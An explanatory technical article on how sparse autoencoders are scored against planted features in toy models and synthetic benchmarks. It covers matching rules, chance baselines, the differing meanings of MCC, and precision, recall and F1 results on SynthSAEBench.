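# Scoring interpretability methods against planted features: recall, coverage, correlation and sign in toy models

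## What is a planted feature, and what counts as recovering it?

A planted feature is a feature that an experimenter puts into artificial data or a small neural network to test whether an interpretability method finds it. Interpretability methods try to explain what a network computes by breaking its internal states into parts, called features. In a language model, one feature might correspond to text in French and another to any mention of a dog. A method returns a list of candidate features, which is hard to check because nobody knows the right answers for a real network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call this lack of ground truth a critical challenge for the field. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a verbal description predicts when a candidate feature is active.

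When features are planted, the experimenter knows every feature and its value on every sample, and so can mark a method's output right or wrong. Those marks apply only to the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe their benchmark of this kind, *SynthSAEBench*, as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails when its own assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing the test does not show that a method works on a real model.

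### Features as directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for one input, one number per neuron. Most work on planted features assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. When a feature is present, it adds some multiple of its direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these contributions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a layer has to carry more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

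A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading along one picks up part of the others. The overlap causes little error if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most samples. The smallest case is two features in one dimension, called an antipodal pair. One points along u and the other along −u, so the layer stores the first value minus the second. A positive number indicates the first feature and a negative number the second. The reading fails only when both are present and cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for two independent features that each take the value 1 with probability p and are otherwise absent. Both are present in a fraction p² of samples, which is one in 400 at p = 0.05. Separating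 the features this well requires a nonlinear decoder, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Researchers disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-read neurons of an early image model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Toy experiments are valid either way because the experimenter builds in the overlap, but they would be less relevant to real models if such overlap turned out to be rare.

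### Sparse autoencoders

The method that researchers most often score against planted features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained on activation vectors. It rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. Its learned units are called latents. Latent k has an encoder, which computes how active the latent is, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the output:

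zₖ = ReLU(eₖ · (x − b) + aₖ)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here eₖ holds the encoder's weights, aₖ shifts the point at which the latent becomes active, dₖ is the decoder direction, and b is an offset common to all samples. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent of this kind is either zero (inactive) or positive (active). Training reduces the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂ while keeping most latents inactive. An L1 SAE keeps them inactive by penalizing the sum of the latents' values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each sample and sets the rest to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per sample, and L0 also refers to the average number of planted features present per sample.

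No term in this objective rewards the decoder directions for matching the planted ones. In 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture tested whether the directions match anyway, using artificial vectors with twice as many features as dimensions. The directions did match, over a range of L1 penalties that spanned almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed its input well, but its directions matched the planted ones poorly.

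Korznikov and colleagues set a harder problem, with 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 of them present in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. A BatchTopK SAE, a common type that picks the largest latent values across a whole batch of samples, explained about 67% of the variance in the data. But only three of the planted directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test, so the task was possible. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while recovering almost none of the planted directions.

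### The generating equation

Nearly all of these experiments rest on one equation:

x = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c_N u_N + ε

- x is the activation vector of one sample.
- N is the number of planted features.
- uⱼ is the direction of feature j, a vector of length 1 that stays the same across samples.
- cⱼ is the true coefficient, a signed number that gives the strength of feature j in this sample and is zero when the feature is absent.
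- ε is noise, meaning anything in the vector that the planted features do not account for. Many generators leave it out.

Korznikov and colleagues set each feature's coefficient in two steps. They first draw a 0 or a 1 to decide whether the feature is present, then draw its size from a separate distribution. A method can therefore correctly detect that a feature is present but get its size wrong. In their constant-rate setting, each of the 3,200 features is present with probability 0.00625, which gives an average of 20 features per sample.

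Their sizes are always positive, as are those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. An experimenter can introduce signs by allowing negative coefficients or by planting a second feature in the opposite direction. Both can produce the same vector, because −2 times a feature's direction u equals +2 times −u. The answer key can therefore list either one signed feature or two opposite ones, and this choice changes how many features a method has to find. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both descriptions, planting features in opposite pairs and giving each pair a single signed coefficient.

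### Sampled vectors and trained toy networks

In the simplest toy setting, the experimenter chooses the directions and coefficients and samples activation vectors directly from the equation, so both are known before any SAE is trained. This approach scales well. For example, the standard SynthSAEBench data has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

The other setting trains a small network and takes the activation vectors from inside it. Elhage and colleagues fed their network a list of values c = (c₁, …, c_N), each one zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

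h = Wc

c′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden vector h is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by its input value. This is the generating equation without noise, except that training, rather than the experimenter, sets the directions. Training also sets the lengths of the columns, so the amount of feature j in h is cⱼ multiplied by the length of column j, and a fair score for size has to allow for this.

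A trained network may also leave out some features. In these networks, a feature's column has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it does not, so the list of features to be found has to be measured after training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained a network to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions, with each input zero 95% of the time and each feature counting 10% less in the training loss than the one before. The network kept 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. An SAE trained on the network's hidden vectors cannot find those 10, so an SAE that found all 22 others would score 69% if measured against all 32.

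Scoring against the full list of planted features can also overstate how many the SAE recovered. The column of a dropped feature is very short but still has a direction, and cosine similarity ignores length, so a latent can match it. One of Bal's SAEs had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90 for each of the 22 features the network kept and for two of the 10 it dropped, which gave a count of 24 out of 32.

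The list read off the weights can be wrong if the network has not finished training. Bal also trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. With inputs zero 99% of the time, about 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none were after 8,000. Rare features supply little training signal, so the networks were still learning at 1,500 steps.

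The cut-off for a "short" column matters too. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, checked how the features' shares of the hidden dimensions add up in 12 trained toy networks. For two networks, ignoring every column shorter than 0.2 gave the opposite result from a version of the check that discounts short columns gradually.

### Five parts of recovery

Shi and colleagues define identification of features as recovering their directions "up to permutation, sign, and scale". Under this definition, the latents can be in any order, and a recovered direction still counts if it is flipped or rescaled. This is reasonable if the aim is a list of axes, but too lenient for someone who wants to use a latent to flag when a feature is present, or to push a model's behaviour one way and not the other.

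A fuller account of recovery has five parts. The method should find the feature's direction. Its latent should fire on the samples that contain the feature and on no others. The latent's value should match the true coefficient in both size and sign. The fifth part is how many latents the method uses for the feature, since it may split one feature among several latents or use one latent for two features.

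A small example shows how these come apart. Take three planted features in two dimensions, u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1, 0) and u₃ = (0, 1). The first two are an antipodal pair and lie on the same axis, the line through a direction and its opposite. Let each feature appear alone with a coefficient of 2, which gives the activation vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose an SAE has learned two latents:

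- Latent A has the decoder direction (1, 0), and its value is 0.8 times the first coordinate, or zero if that is negative.
- Latent B has the decoder direction (0, 1), and its value is the second coordinate, or zero if that is negative.

Latent B recovers feature 3 perfectly, firing with a value of 2. Latent A fires on feature 1 with the right direction and sign, but its value of 1.6 is 20% too low. Neither latent fires on feature 2, and the reconstruction is (0, 0). However, latent A lies on the same axis as feature 2, pointing the opposite way. A score that ignores the sign of the cosine, as many do, therefore counts feature 2 as recovered by A and gives the whole SAE a perfect average of 1.0.

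| Part of recovery | Scores that test it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Matched cosine similarity; feature recall (share of planted features with a well-aligned latent) | 3 of 3 features, ignoring sign |
| Firing | Firing recall (share of samples containing a feature on which its matched latent fires); fired fraction (the same share, used as a check before an intervention) | 2 of 3 features |
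| Size | Correlation with the true coefficients; calibration slope (factor by which an estimate must be multiplied to fit best) | 1 of 3 features |
| Sign | Sign agreement; directional recall (share of planted shifts in one direction that a detector flags at a fixed false positive rate) | 2 of 3 features |
| Number of latents | Pair consolidation rate (share of antipodal pairs for which one latent lies on the axis and has the right sign on both sides) | 2 latents for 3 features; 0 of 1 pairs |

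Coverage is the share of targets whose individual score passes a set threshold. It has no row because it can be computed from any of these scores. A perfect score in one row can also miss an error that another row shows. For feature 1, latent A's value has a correlation of 1 with the true coefficient despite being the wrong size, because multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change correlation. Only the calibration slope, 2 / 1.6 = 1.25, shows the error in size.

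Trained SAEs make the same mistakes. Bal found latents that lay on the axis of an antipodal pair but fired for only one of its two features. Bal also measured how much the penalty in an L1 SAE shrinks active values by pulling them towards zero. When the same latents were kept active and only their values were readjusted to improve the reconstruction, those values rose by 22.5% on average. The same procedure barely changed the average value in a TopK SAE.

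Of these, only the number of latents has no single right answer. Adding a third latent along u₂ would repair the example, and so would letting latent A take negative values, so that it covers both sides of the axis by itself. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* takes the second approach and gives its SAE half as many latents as the ordinary SAE it is compared with. For SAEs whose latents cannot be negative, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best solution for data consisting of a single number. That solution uses one latent if the number is usually zero, and two latents with opposite directions if it usually is not. A count of latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the planted feature is present and whether the SAE allows negative values.

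A planted feature has a known direction and known firings, but an SAE may not be able to recover both as well as it could recover either one alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scores the two separately on data from SynthSAEBench. The scores peak at different values of L0, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey, so tuning an SAE for the best-aligned directions makes its latents fire less accurately than they could.

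## How is a learned unit matched to a planted feature, and what would chance score?

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so a researcher has to decide which latent stands for which planted feature before scoring anything. This pairing is called the match, and the common rules for choosing it can give different results for the same SAE. Latents that point in random directions can also score fairly well under all of these rules, especially when the activation vectors have few dimensions.

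### Matching rules

Most rules compare a latent's decoder direction d with a planted direction u by their cosine similarity:

cos(d, u) = (d · u) / (|d| |u|)

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them, and opposite directions score −1. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees and a cosine of 0.8 is about 37 degrees, so even a high threshold allows some misalignment. Korznikov and colleagues use the signed cosine, so a latent along −u is the worst possible match for u, while Bal uses the absolute value, so the same latent is a perfect match.

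The simplest rule gives each planted feature the latent with the highest cosine, even if another feature already has that latent. Averaging these best cosines gives the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture used in their 2022 experiments:

MMCS = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ cos(dₖ, uⱼ)

For each of the N planted features, the formula takes the highest value over all latents k. Latents that are not the best match for any feature don't affect the score, so it also works when the SAE's dictionary (its full set of decoder directions) is larger than the planted one. Conjecture found almost complete recovery with dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the planted set. The surplus latents would still be a nuisance to anyone who had to interpret them all.

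Matching can also start from the latents, with each latent assigned the planted feature closest to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this to decide which feature each latent should detect, then measure how well it does so. Every latent gets a feature, even if the fit is poor, but some planted features may get no latent.

One-to-one matching pairs each latent with at most one feature and each feature with at most one latent. The usual choice is the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds it exactly without trying every possible pairing, of which there are more than two billion billion for 20 latents and 20 features. A quicker, greedy procedure matches the latent and feature with the highest cosine, sets both aside, and repeats. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the Hungarian algorithm,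 but falls back on a greedy approximation when the two dictionaries differ in size. "Greedy matching" can also mean the simplest rule, in which features can share a latent.

When coefficients are signed, an ordinary SAE needs two latents to cover both sides of an axis, and one-to-one matching would credit only one of them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* therefore matches its own signed latents to axes one-to-one, but allows two latents per axis for an ordinary SAE, the one best aligned with u and the one best aligned with −u, provided that both are close enough. This second rule can match the same latent to two axes, so the comparison, if anything, favors the ordinary SAE.

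### How the rules disagree

Suppose there are two planted features and two latents, with these cosines:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Feature B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Count a feature as recovered if its match has a cosine of at least 0.9. Three of the rules then give three different answers:

| Rule | Match for A | Match for B | Average | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
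| Best latent per feature | Latent 1 (0.95) | Latent 1 (0.90) | 0.925 | A and B |
| One-to-one, highest total | Latent 2 (0.60) | Latent 1 (0.90) | 0.75 | B |
| One-to-one, highest cosine first | Latent 1 (0.95) | Latent 2 (0.10) | 0.525 | A |

When the same latent is the best match for two planted features, A and B, best-latent matching can count both as recovered, even though someone using that latent as a detector could not tell A from B. The main argument for one-to-one matching is that it prevents this double counting.

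But the Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine, regardless of the bar for recovery. It therefore matches latent 1 to B, with a cosine of 0.90, and leaves A with 0.60, even though latent 1's cosine with A is 0.95. If B's cosine with latent 1 were 0.89, the algorithm would choose the same pairs and neither feature would count as recovered.

The argument for letting features share a latent is that sharing is informative. In the example, both features count as recovered but match the same latent, which is a plain sign that the SAE has merged A and B. One-to-one matching instead leaves A with a mediocre cosine, as if the SAE had simply learned it badly. Bal found sharing on a larger scale in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Across 83 concepts from unrelated subjects, a handful of latents were repeatedly the closest match, each for dozens of concepts. Most of these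 matches were poor, since only seven of the 83 concepts counted as recovered, but a one-to-one rule would have hidden the pattern by giving every concept its own latent.

The expected amount of double counting depends on the bar and on how close together the planted features are. A latent can be within an angle θ of two features only if they are within 2θ of each other. With a bar of t, the cosine between the two features must be at least 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 for a bar of 0.9 and 0.28 for a bar of 0.8. (If the score ignores sign, the features can also be nearly opposite.) In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, which has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each feature has on average about seven others with a cosine above 0.28. A latent halfway between two such neighbours would pass the paper's bar of 0.8 for both. With a bar of 0.9, a latent would almost never pass for two features.

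Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, object that pairwise similarities ignore how all the latents share the available counterparts. Their alternative, designed for comparing two SAEs, can split a latent's weight among several counterparts, within limits set by how strongly each one is active. This avoids choosing between unrestricted reuse and none, but it produces a table of fractions that is harder to read than a count. For planted features, a simpler remedy is to report the one-to-one average together with the number of different latents that best-latent matching uses.

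### The mean correlation coefficient

Much of the SAE literature reports the one-to-one average under the name "mean correlation coefficient" (MCC). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for any two dictionaries. With L latents and N planted features, it is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × (the highest possible sum of |cos(dₖ, uⱼ)| over one-to-one pairs)

The divisor is the size of the smaller dictionary, because that is the largest possible number of pairs. So when the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, the unmatched features don't lower the score.

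Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using fewer latents than planted features in their benchmark (4,096 for 16,384), arguing that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of features in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes an ideal SAE for this data, whose decoder directions are exactly the first 4,096 planted ones. Its MCC is 1, meaning that it is as good as an SAE of this size can be, but it finds only 25% of the planted features. MMCS, which averages over all the planted features, would give the same SAE about 0.35, of which 0.25 comes from the features it found and 0.10 from chance resemblances to the other 12,288.

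MCC also doesn't show whether many latents match the same few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score for this called feature uniqueness. They find the closest planted feature for each latent, count the different features, and divide by the number of latents. In the two-feature example, both latents are closest to A, so uniqueness is 0.5. A value of 1 means that every latent is closest to a different feature, but those features may not be close. Even if each of 4,096 latents were matched at random to one of 16,384 features, about 3,600 different features would appear, giving a uniqueness of 0.88, so the score is informative only alongside the cosines.

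### Two other scores called MCC

The name MCC comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals into their sources. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this older MCC to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. It compares values rather than directions, using the Pearson correlation across samples between each true variable and each learned one. The score is the average absolute correlation under the best one-to-one pairing, and *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives the formula.

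The two versions of MCC can give completely different scores. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct their input exactly. They also prove that two latents can have perfectly proportional activations but decoder directions at right angles. An SAE could therefore recover every planted direction and score a cosine-based MCC of 1 while its latents fire on the wrong samples, which would lower the older, activation-based MCC.

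O'Neill and colleagues compute Pearson correlations for both the latents' values and the dictionary vectors, so their MCC can refer to either. For vectors, a Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average entry. This subtraction makes little difference for random directions in hundreds of dimensions, but in two dimensions its effect can be large. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but a correlation of −1.

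MCC is also the usual abbreviation for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which rates a yes-or-no classifier from its counts of true and false positives and negatives. It equals the Pearson correlation between two variables that are each 0 or 1. The same paper could easily use it to measure whether a latent fires on the right samples, so a reader who sees "MCC = 0.7" needs to check whether it was computed from angles, values or firings.

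### The chance level

Suppose an SAE has learned nothing and its latents point in random directions. If we rotate the axes so that a planted direction is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between it and a latent is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The first coordinate averages zero, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

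A single random latent is unlikely to resemble a given feature, but best-latent matching picks the closest latent in the whole dictionary. In 100 dimensions, the cosines between a feature and random latents are close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of 3,200 such cosines averages about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a random dictionary of 3,200 latents would have an MMCS of about 0.35.

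With M latents in d dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance is approximately √(2 ln M / d). This gives 0.40 here, which is somewhat too high, but the formula shows that the dimension matters much more than the dictionary size. Doubling the number of latents to 6,400 adds less than 0.02. Ignoring the sign has the same effect as doubling, because each latent can then match in either direction. Halving the number of dimensions to 50 raises the best cosine to about 0.48.

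The same calculation gives very different chance levels for experiments that report similar scores:

| Setting | Dimensions | Latents | Sign | Average best cosine by chance | Features with a random latent above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 8 | 16 | Ignored | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| Bal | 8 | 128 | Ignored | 0.83 | 11% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | Counted | 0.35 | Practically none |
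| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 4,096 | Ignored | 0.14 | Practically none |

The arithmetic can be checked against a figure from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who report that the absolute cosine between a planted feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15 in their data. The calculation also gives 0.15 for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions.

Some recovery rates are close to chance. Bal counts a feature as recovered at an absolute cosine of 0.90. Even at this high threshold, random directions would recover 11% of the 22 features that the toy network kept. TopK SAEs with k = 13 also recovered 11% on average, and L1 SAEs with the weakest penalty recovered 15%, so by this score these badly tuned SAEs had learned almost nothing about the planted directions. TopK SAEs with k = 4 recovered all 22 features, far more than chance would explain.

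In 100 dimensions, by contrast, a random latent almost never reaches a cosine of 0.8, so chance does not explain the three features out of 3,200 that the BatchTopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues recovered.

An average score also has to be compared with its chance level. Song and colleagues planted 16 random features in 8 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16 latents. The TopK SAE had an MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE had 0.63. If the latents were random directions, matching each feature to its best latent would give an average of 0.68. One-to-one matching must score lower, because two features can't share a latent. By a rough estimate, its chance level is a little above 0.6, so the standard SAE's 0.63 is hard to distinguish from the score of random directions. A similar score is much stronger evidence of recovery in 768 dimensions. The trained SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*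 have MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79, where random latents would have about 0.15.

The chance level of the older MCC depends on the number of samples. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the learned values are unrelated to the true ones, the score grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of learned variables and n is the number of samples. This is the formula for cosines with samples in place of dimensions. With 3,200 latents and 1,000 samples, it gives 0.13. Adding samples lowers this chance level but not the chance level of a cosine.

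### Building a baseline

The chance level is usually easier to simulate than to derive, particularly for one-to-one matching, which has no simple formula. The researcher draws as many random unit vectors as the SAE has latents, filling each vector with normally distributed numbers and dividing it by its length. They then apply the same matching rule, treatment of sign and threshold as for the trained SAE. Repeating this with fresh vectors shows how much the chance level varies, which matters when there are only 16 or 22 features.

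Random vectors spread evenly over all directions can set too low a baseline. If the planted features occupy only 20 of 768 dimensions, an SAE may learn to keep its latents within those 20 without finding any of the features. The relevant spread of cosine similarities is then 1/√20, or 0.22, instead of 0.04. A fairer baseline draws its vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that they tend to point in the directions in which the data vary most. Korznikov and colleagues use both kinds of random vector in their language-model experiments, where they fix an SAE's decoder at random directions and train only the rest.

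Another way to estimate the chance score is to keep the trained latents and replace the features. The researcher draws a second set of feature directions from the same generator, leaves them out of the data, and scores the SAE against them. The SAE's score on these decoys can't come from having learned them. This method also preserves any clustering among the trained latents, which replacing them with random vectors would not.

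A shuffled control is useful only if the shuffle changes what the score measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses two SAEs with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder as controls. If a shuffle only swaps whole decoder directions between latents, the set of directions stays the same, so MMCS and the cosine-based MCC do not change. That shuffle is still a useful control for scores that also depend on when each latent fires. For a score based only on direction, the shuffle has to scramble the entries within each decoder vector, separately for every latent.

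## Does recall count features found or firings caught?

Recall is the share of targets that a method finds, and with planted features the targets can be either features or samples. Feature recall is the share of planted features that have a sufficiently well-aligned latent, so it depends only on decoder directions. Firing recall is the share of samples containing a feature on which its matched latent fires, so it depends on the encoder. An SAE with well-aligned latents for 80 of 100 planted features has a feature recall of 0.80. If each of those latents fires on only half of the samples that contain its feature, each has a firing recall of 0.50. Papers often call either one "recall", and the quickest way to tell which is meant is to check whether the denominator is a number of features or samples.

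### A latent as a detector

A latent that fires on every sample has a perfect firing recall, so recall needs a partner that counts false alarms. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on samples containing its feature. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 90 of them and on 300 others:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
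| Feature present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature absent | 300 | 9,600 | 9,900 |

- Recall = 90 / 100 = 0.90
- Precision = 90 / 390 = 0.23
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.37
- Accuracy = (90 + 9,600) / 10,000 = 96.9%

Recall matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, and this latent misses only one case in ten. Precision matters more to someone who reads the samples on which a latent fires to work out what it represents. Here, more than three quarters of those samples don't contain the feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high. A low F1 doesn't show which one is low, since a latent with a recall of 0.23 and a precision of 0.90 would also get 0.37. Accuracy is close to useless for a rare feature, because a latent that never fired would have 99% accuracy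 on these samples.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common the feature is. The latent in the example fires on 3% of the samples without the feature. If the feature were present in 1,000 samples and the latent kept the same hit and false alarm rates, its precision would be 0.77 and its F1 0.83. If the feature were present in only five, precision would be below 0.02. Two features can therefore differ in F1 only because one is more common. Directional recall avoids this by fixing the false positive rate.

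### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use precision, recall and F1 to score SAEs on SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature is present in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. A sample contains 34 features on average, about 25 of them from the 4,096 most common.

The features also depend on each other. The generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. It then imposes a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time. A child's size also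 rises and falls with its parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents and 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds at each value. Besides L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, they tested three others:

- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents (here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096), and training requires each group to reconstruct the input by itself.
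- A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. It chooses the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts that contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

They score each latent as a detector of its closest planted feature, counting any value above zero as a firing, and average over the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give these results for two values of L0:

| SAE | F1 (L0 = 20) | F1 (L0 = 25) | MCC (L0 = 20) | MCC (L0 = 25) | Variance explained (L0 = 25) |
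|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 80% |
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 84% |

The published precision curves run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and the recall curves from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The F1 values also give a lower bound on both, because a latent with an F1 of F must have a precision and a recall of at least F / (2 − F). At an L0 of 25, average precision and average recall must each be at least 0.78 for the Matryoshka SAE, 0.58 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, 0.39 for the L1 SAE, and 0.29 for Matching Pursuit.

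Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose each latent stands for a different one of the 4,096 most common features, of which about 25 are present per sample. An SAE with an L0 of 45 then produces at least 20 false alarms per sample, so at most 56% of its firings can be correct. An SAE with an L0 of 15 can catch at most 60% of the features present.

Decoder directions are much less sensitive to a high L0. When L0 goes from 20 to 25, the BatchTopK SAE's F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.73, but its MCC rises slightly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports the same pattern across 35 SAEs trained on this data. MCC stays high at high L0, but for most types of SAE, F1 falls once L0 passes a certain point.

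The best F1 in the table, 0.88, is well below what is possible with this data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and their F1 averaged 0.974. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the classifiers learned from labels and each had a threshold tuned to maximize F1, whereas a latent counts as firing at any positive value.

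SAEs have since closed the gap on this benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's developers, describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran experiments with light guidance and raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One change was an encoder that checks its first reconstruction and corrects its choice of latents once. The developer suspects some of the gain comes from tuning to this one synthetic dataset. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a rule that switches off any active latent that contributes little to the reconstruction. The rule removed about a third of the active latents. Switching latents off can't raise recall, so any improvement from this rule must come from fewer false alarms.

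### Matching Pursuit and reconstruction

Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction in the table but the worst F1. Many of its latents are also redundant. At an L0 of 25, about 700 of its 4,096 latents add no new feature to the list of closest matches. Its feature uniqueness is therefore 0.83, below the 0.88 of random pairing.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more. As expected, the other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its F1 and MCC fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap. When thousands of directions share a small space, some combination of wrong latents will often fit a vector well, and a search that keeps refitting the remainder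 is good at finding one. The researchers suggest this may be why simple encoders have been hard to beat.

Later results make that conclusion look too broad. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, (2026) ran a similar sweep with 4,096 latents. When they cut the dimensions from 768 to 256, BatchTopK's MCC fell from 0.73 to 0.49, but Matching Pursuit's fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. When they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, Matching Pursuit had an F1 of 0.78 and BatchTopK only 0.45, the reverse of their order at 4,096 latents.

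The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Vafaii and colleagues averaged F1 over features and did not scale children's sizes by their parents'. Still, a plausible explanation is that Matching Pursuit does badly when it has too few latents. In the narrow SAE, about nine of the 34 features in a typical sample have no latent of their own. After Matching Pursuit subtracts the features that do have latents, those nine remain, and it keeps selecting wrong latents to fit them. An elaborate encoder need not have this problem. Vafaii and colleagues' own method, BeFOND, revises its choice of latents many times for each sample, and it had the best MCC at 4,096 latents and an F1 of 0.97 at 16,384.

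The ranking of the other SAEs depends heavily on training details. In the same wide setting, a JumpReLU SAE's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.85 after training changes that included reviving inactive latents.

### How averaging changes the result

For the ideal SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which reproduces the 4,096 most common features exactly, average firing recall depends on what the average runs over:

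| Average over | Firing recall of the ideal SAE |
|---|---|
| The 4,096 latents | 1.00 |
| The 16,384 planted features, counting those without a latent as zero | 0.25 |
| All occurrences of planted features in the samples | 0.74 |

The average over latents measures how reliable a randomly chosen latent is, which is useful to someone who wants to use the latents of an SAE they already have. The average over features measures the chance that the SAE can detect a feature chosen in advance. The average over occurrences measures the share of features present in a typical sample that the SAE catches. It is higher than the average over features because the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 present in each sample.

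An average over latents can be perfect even if the SAE has found only one of ten planted features. Suppose one feature is easy to detect and all ten of the SAE's latents copy it. Each latent fires on exactly the samples that contain its closest feature, so average recall, precision and F1 are all 1. Recall averaged over features is 0.10, and so is feature uniqueness. An average over latents should therefore always be reported with the number of different features those latents match.

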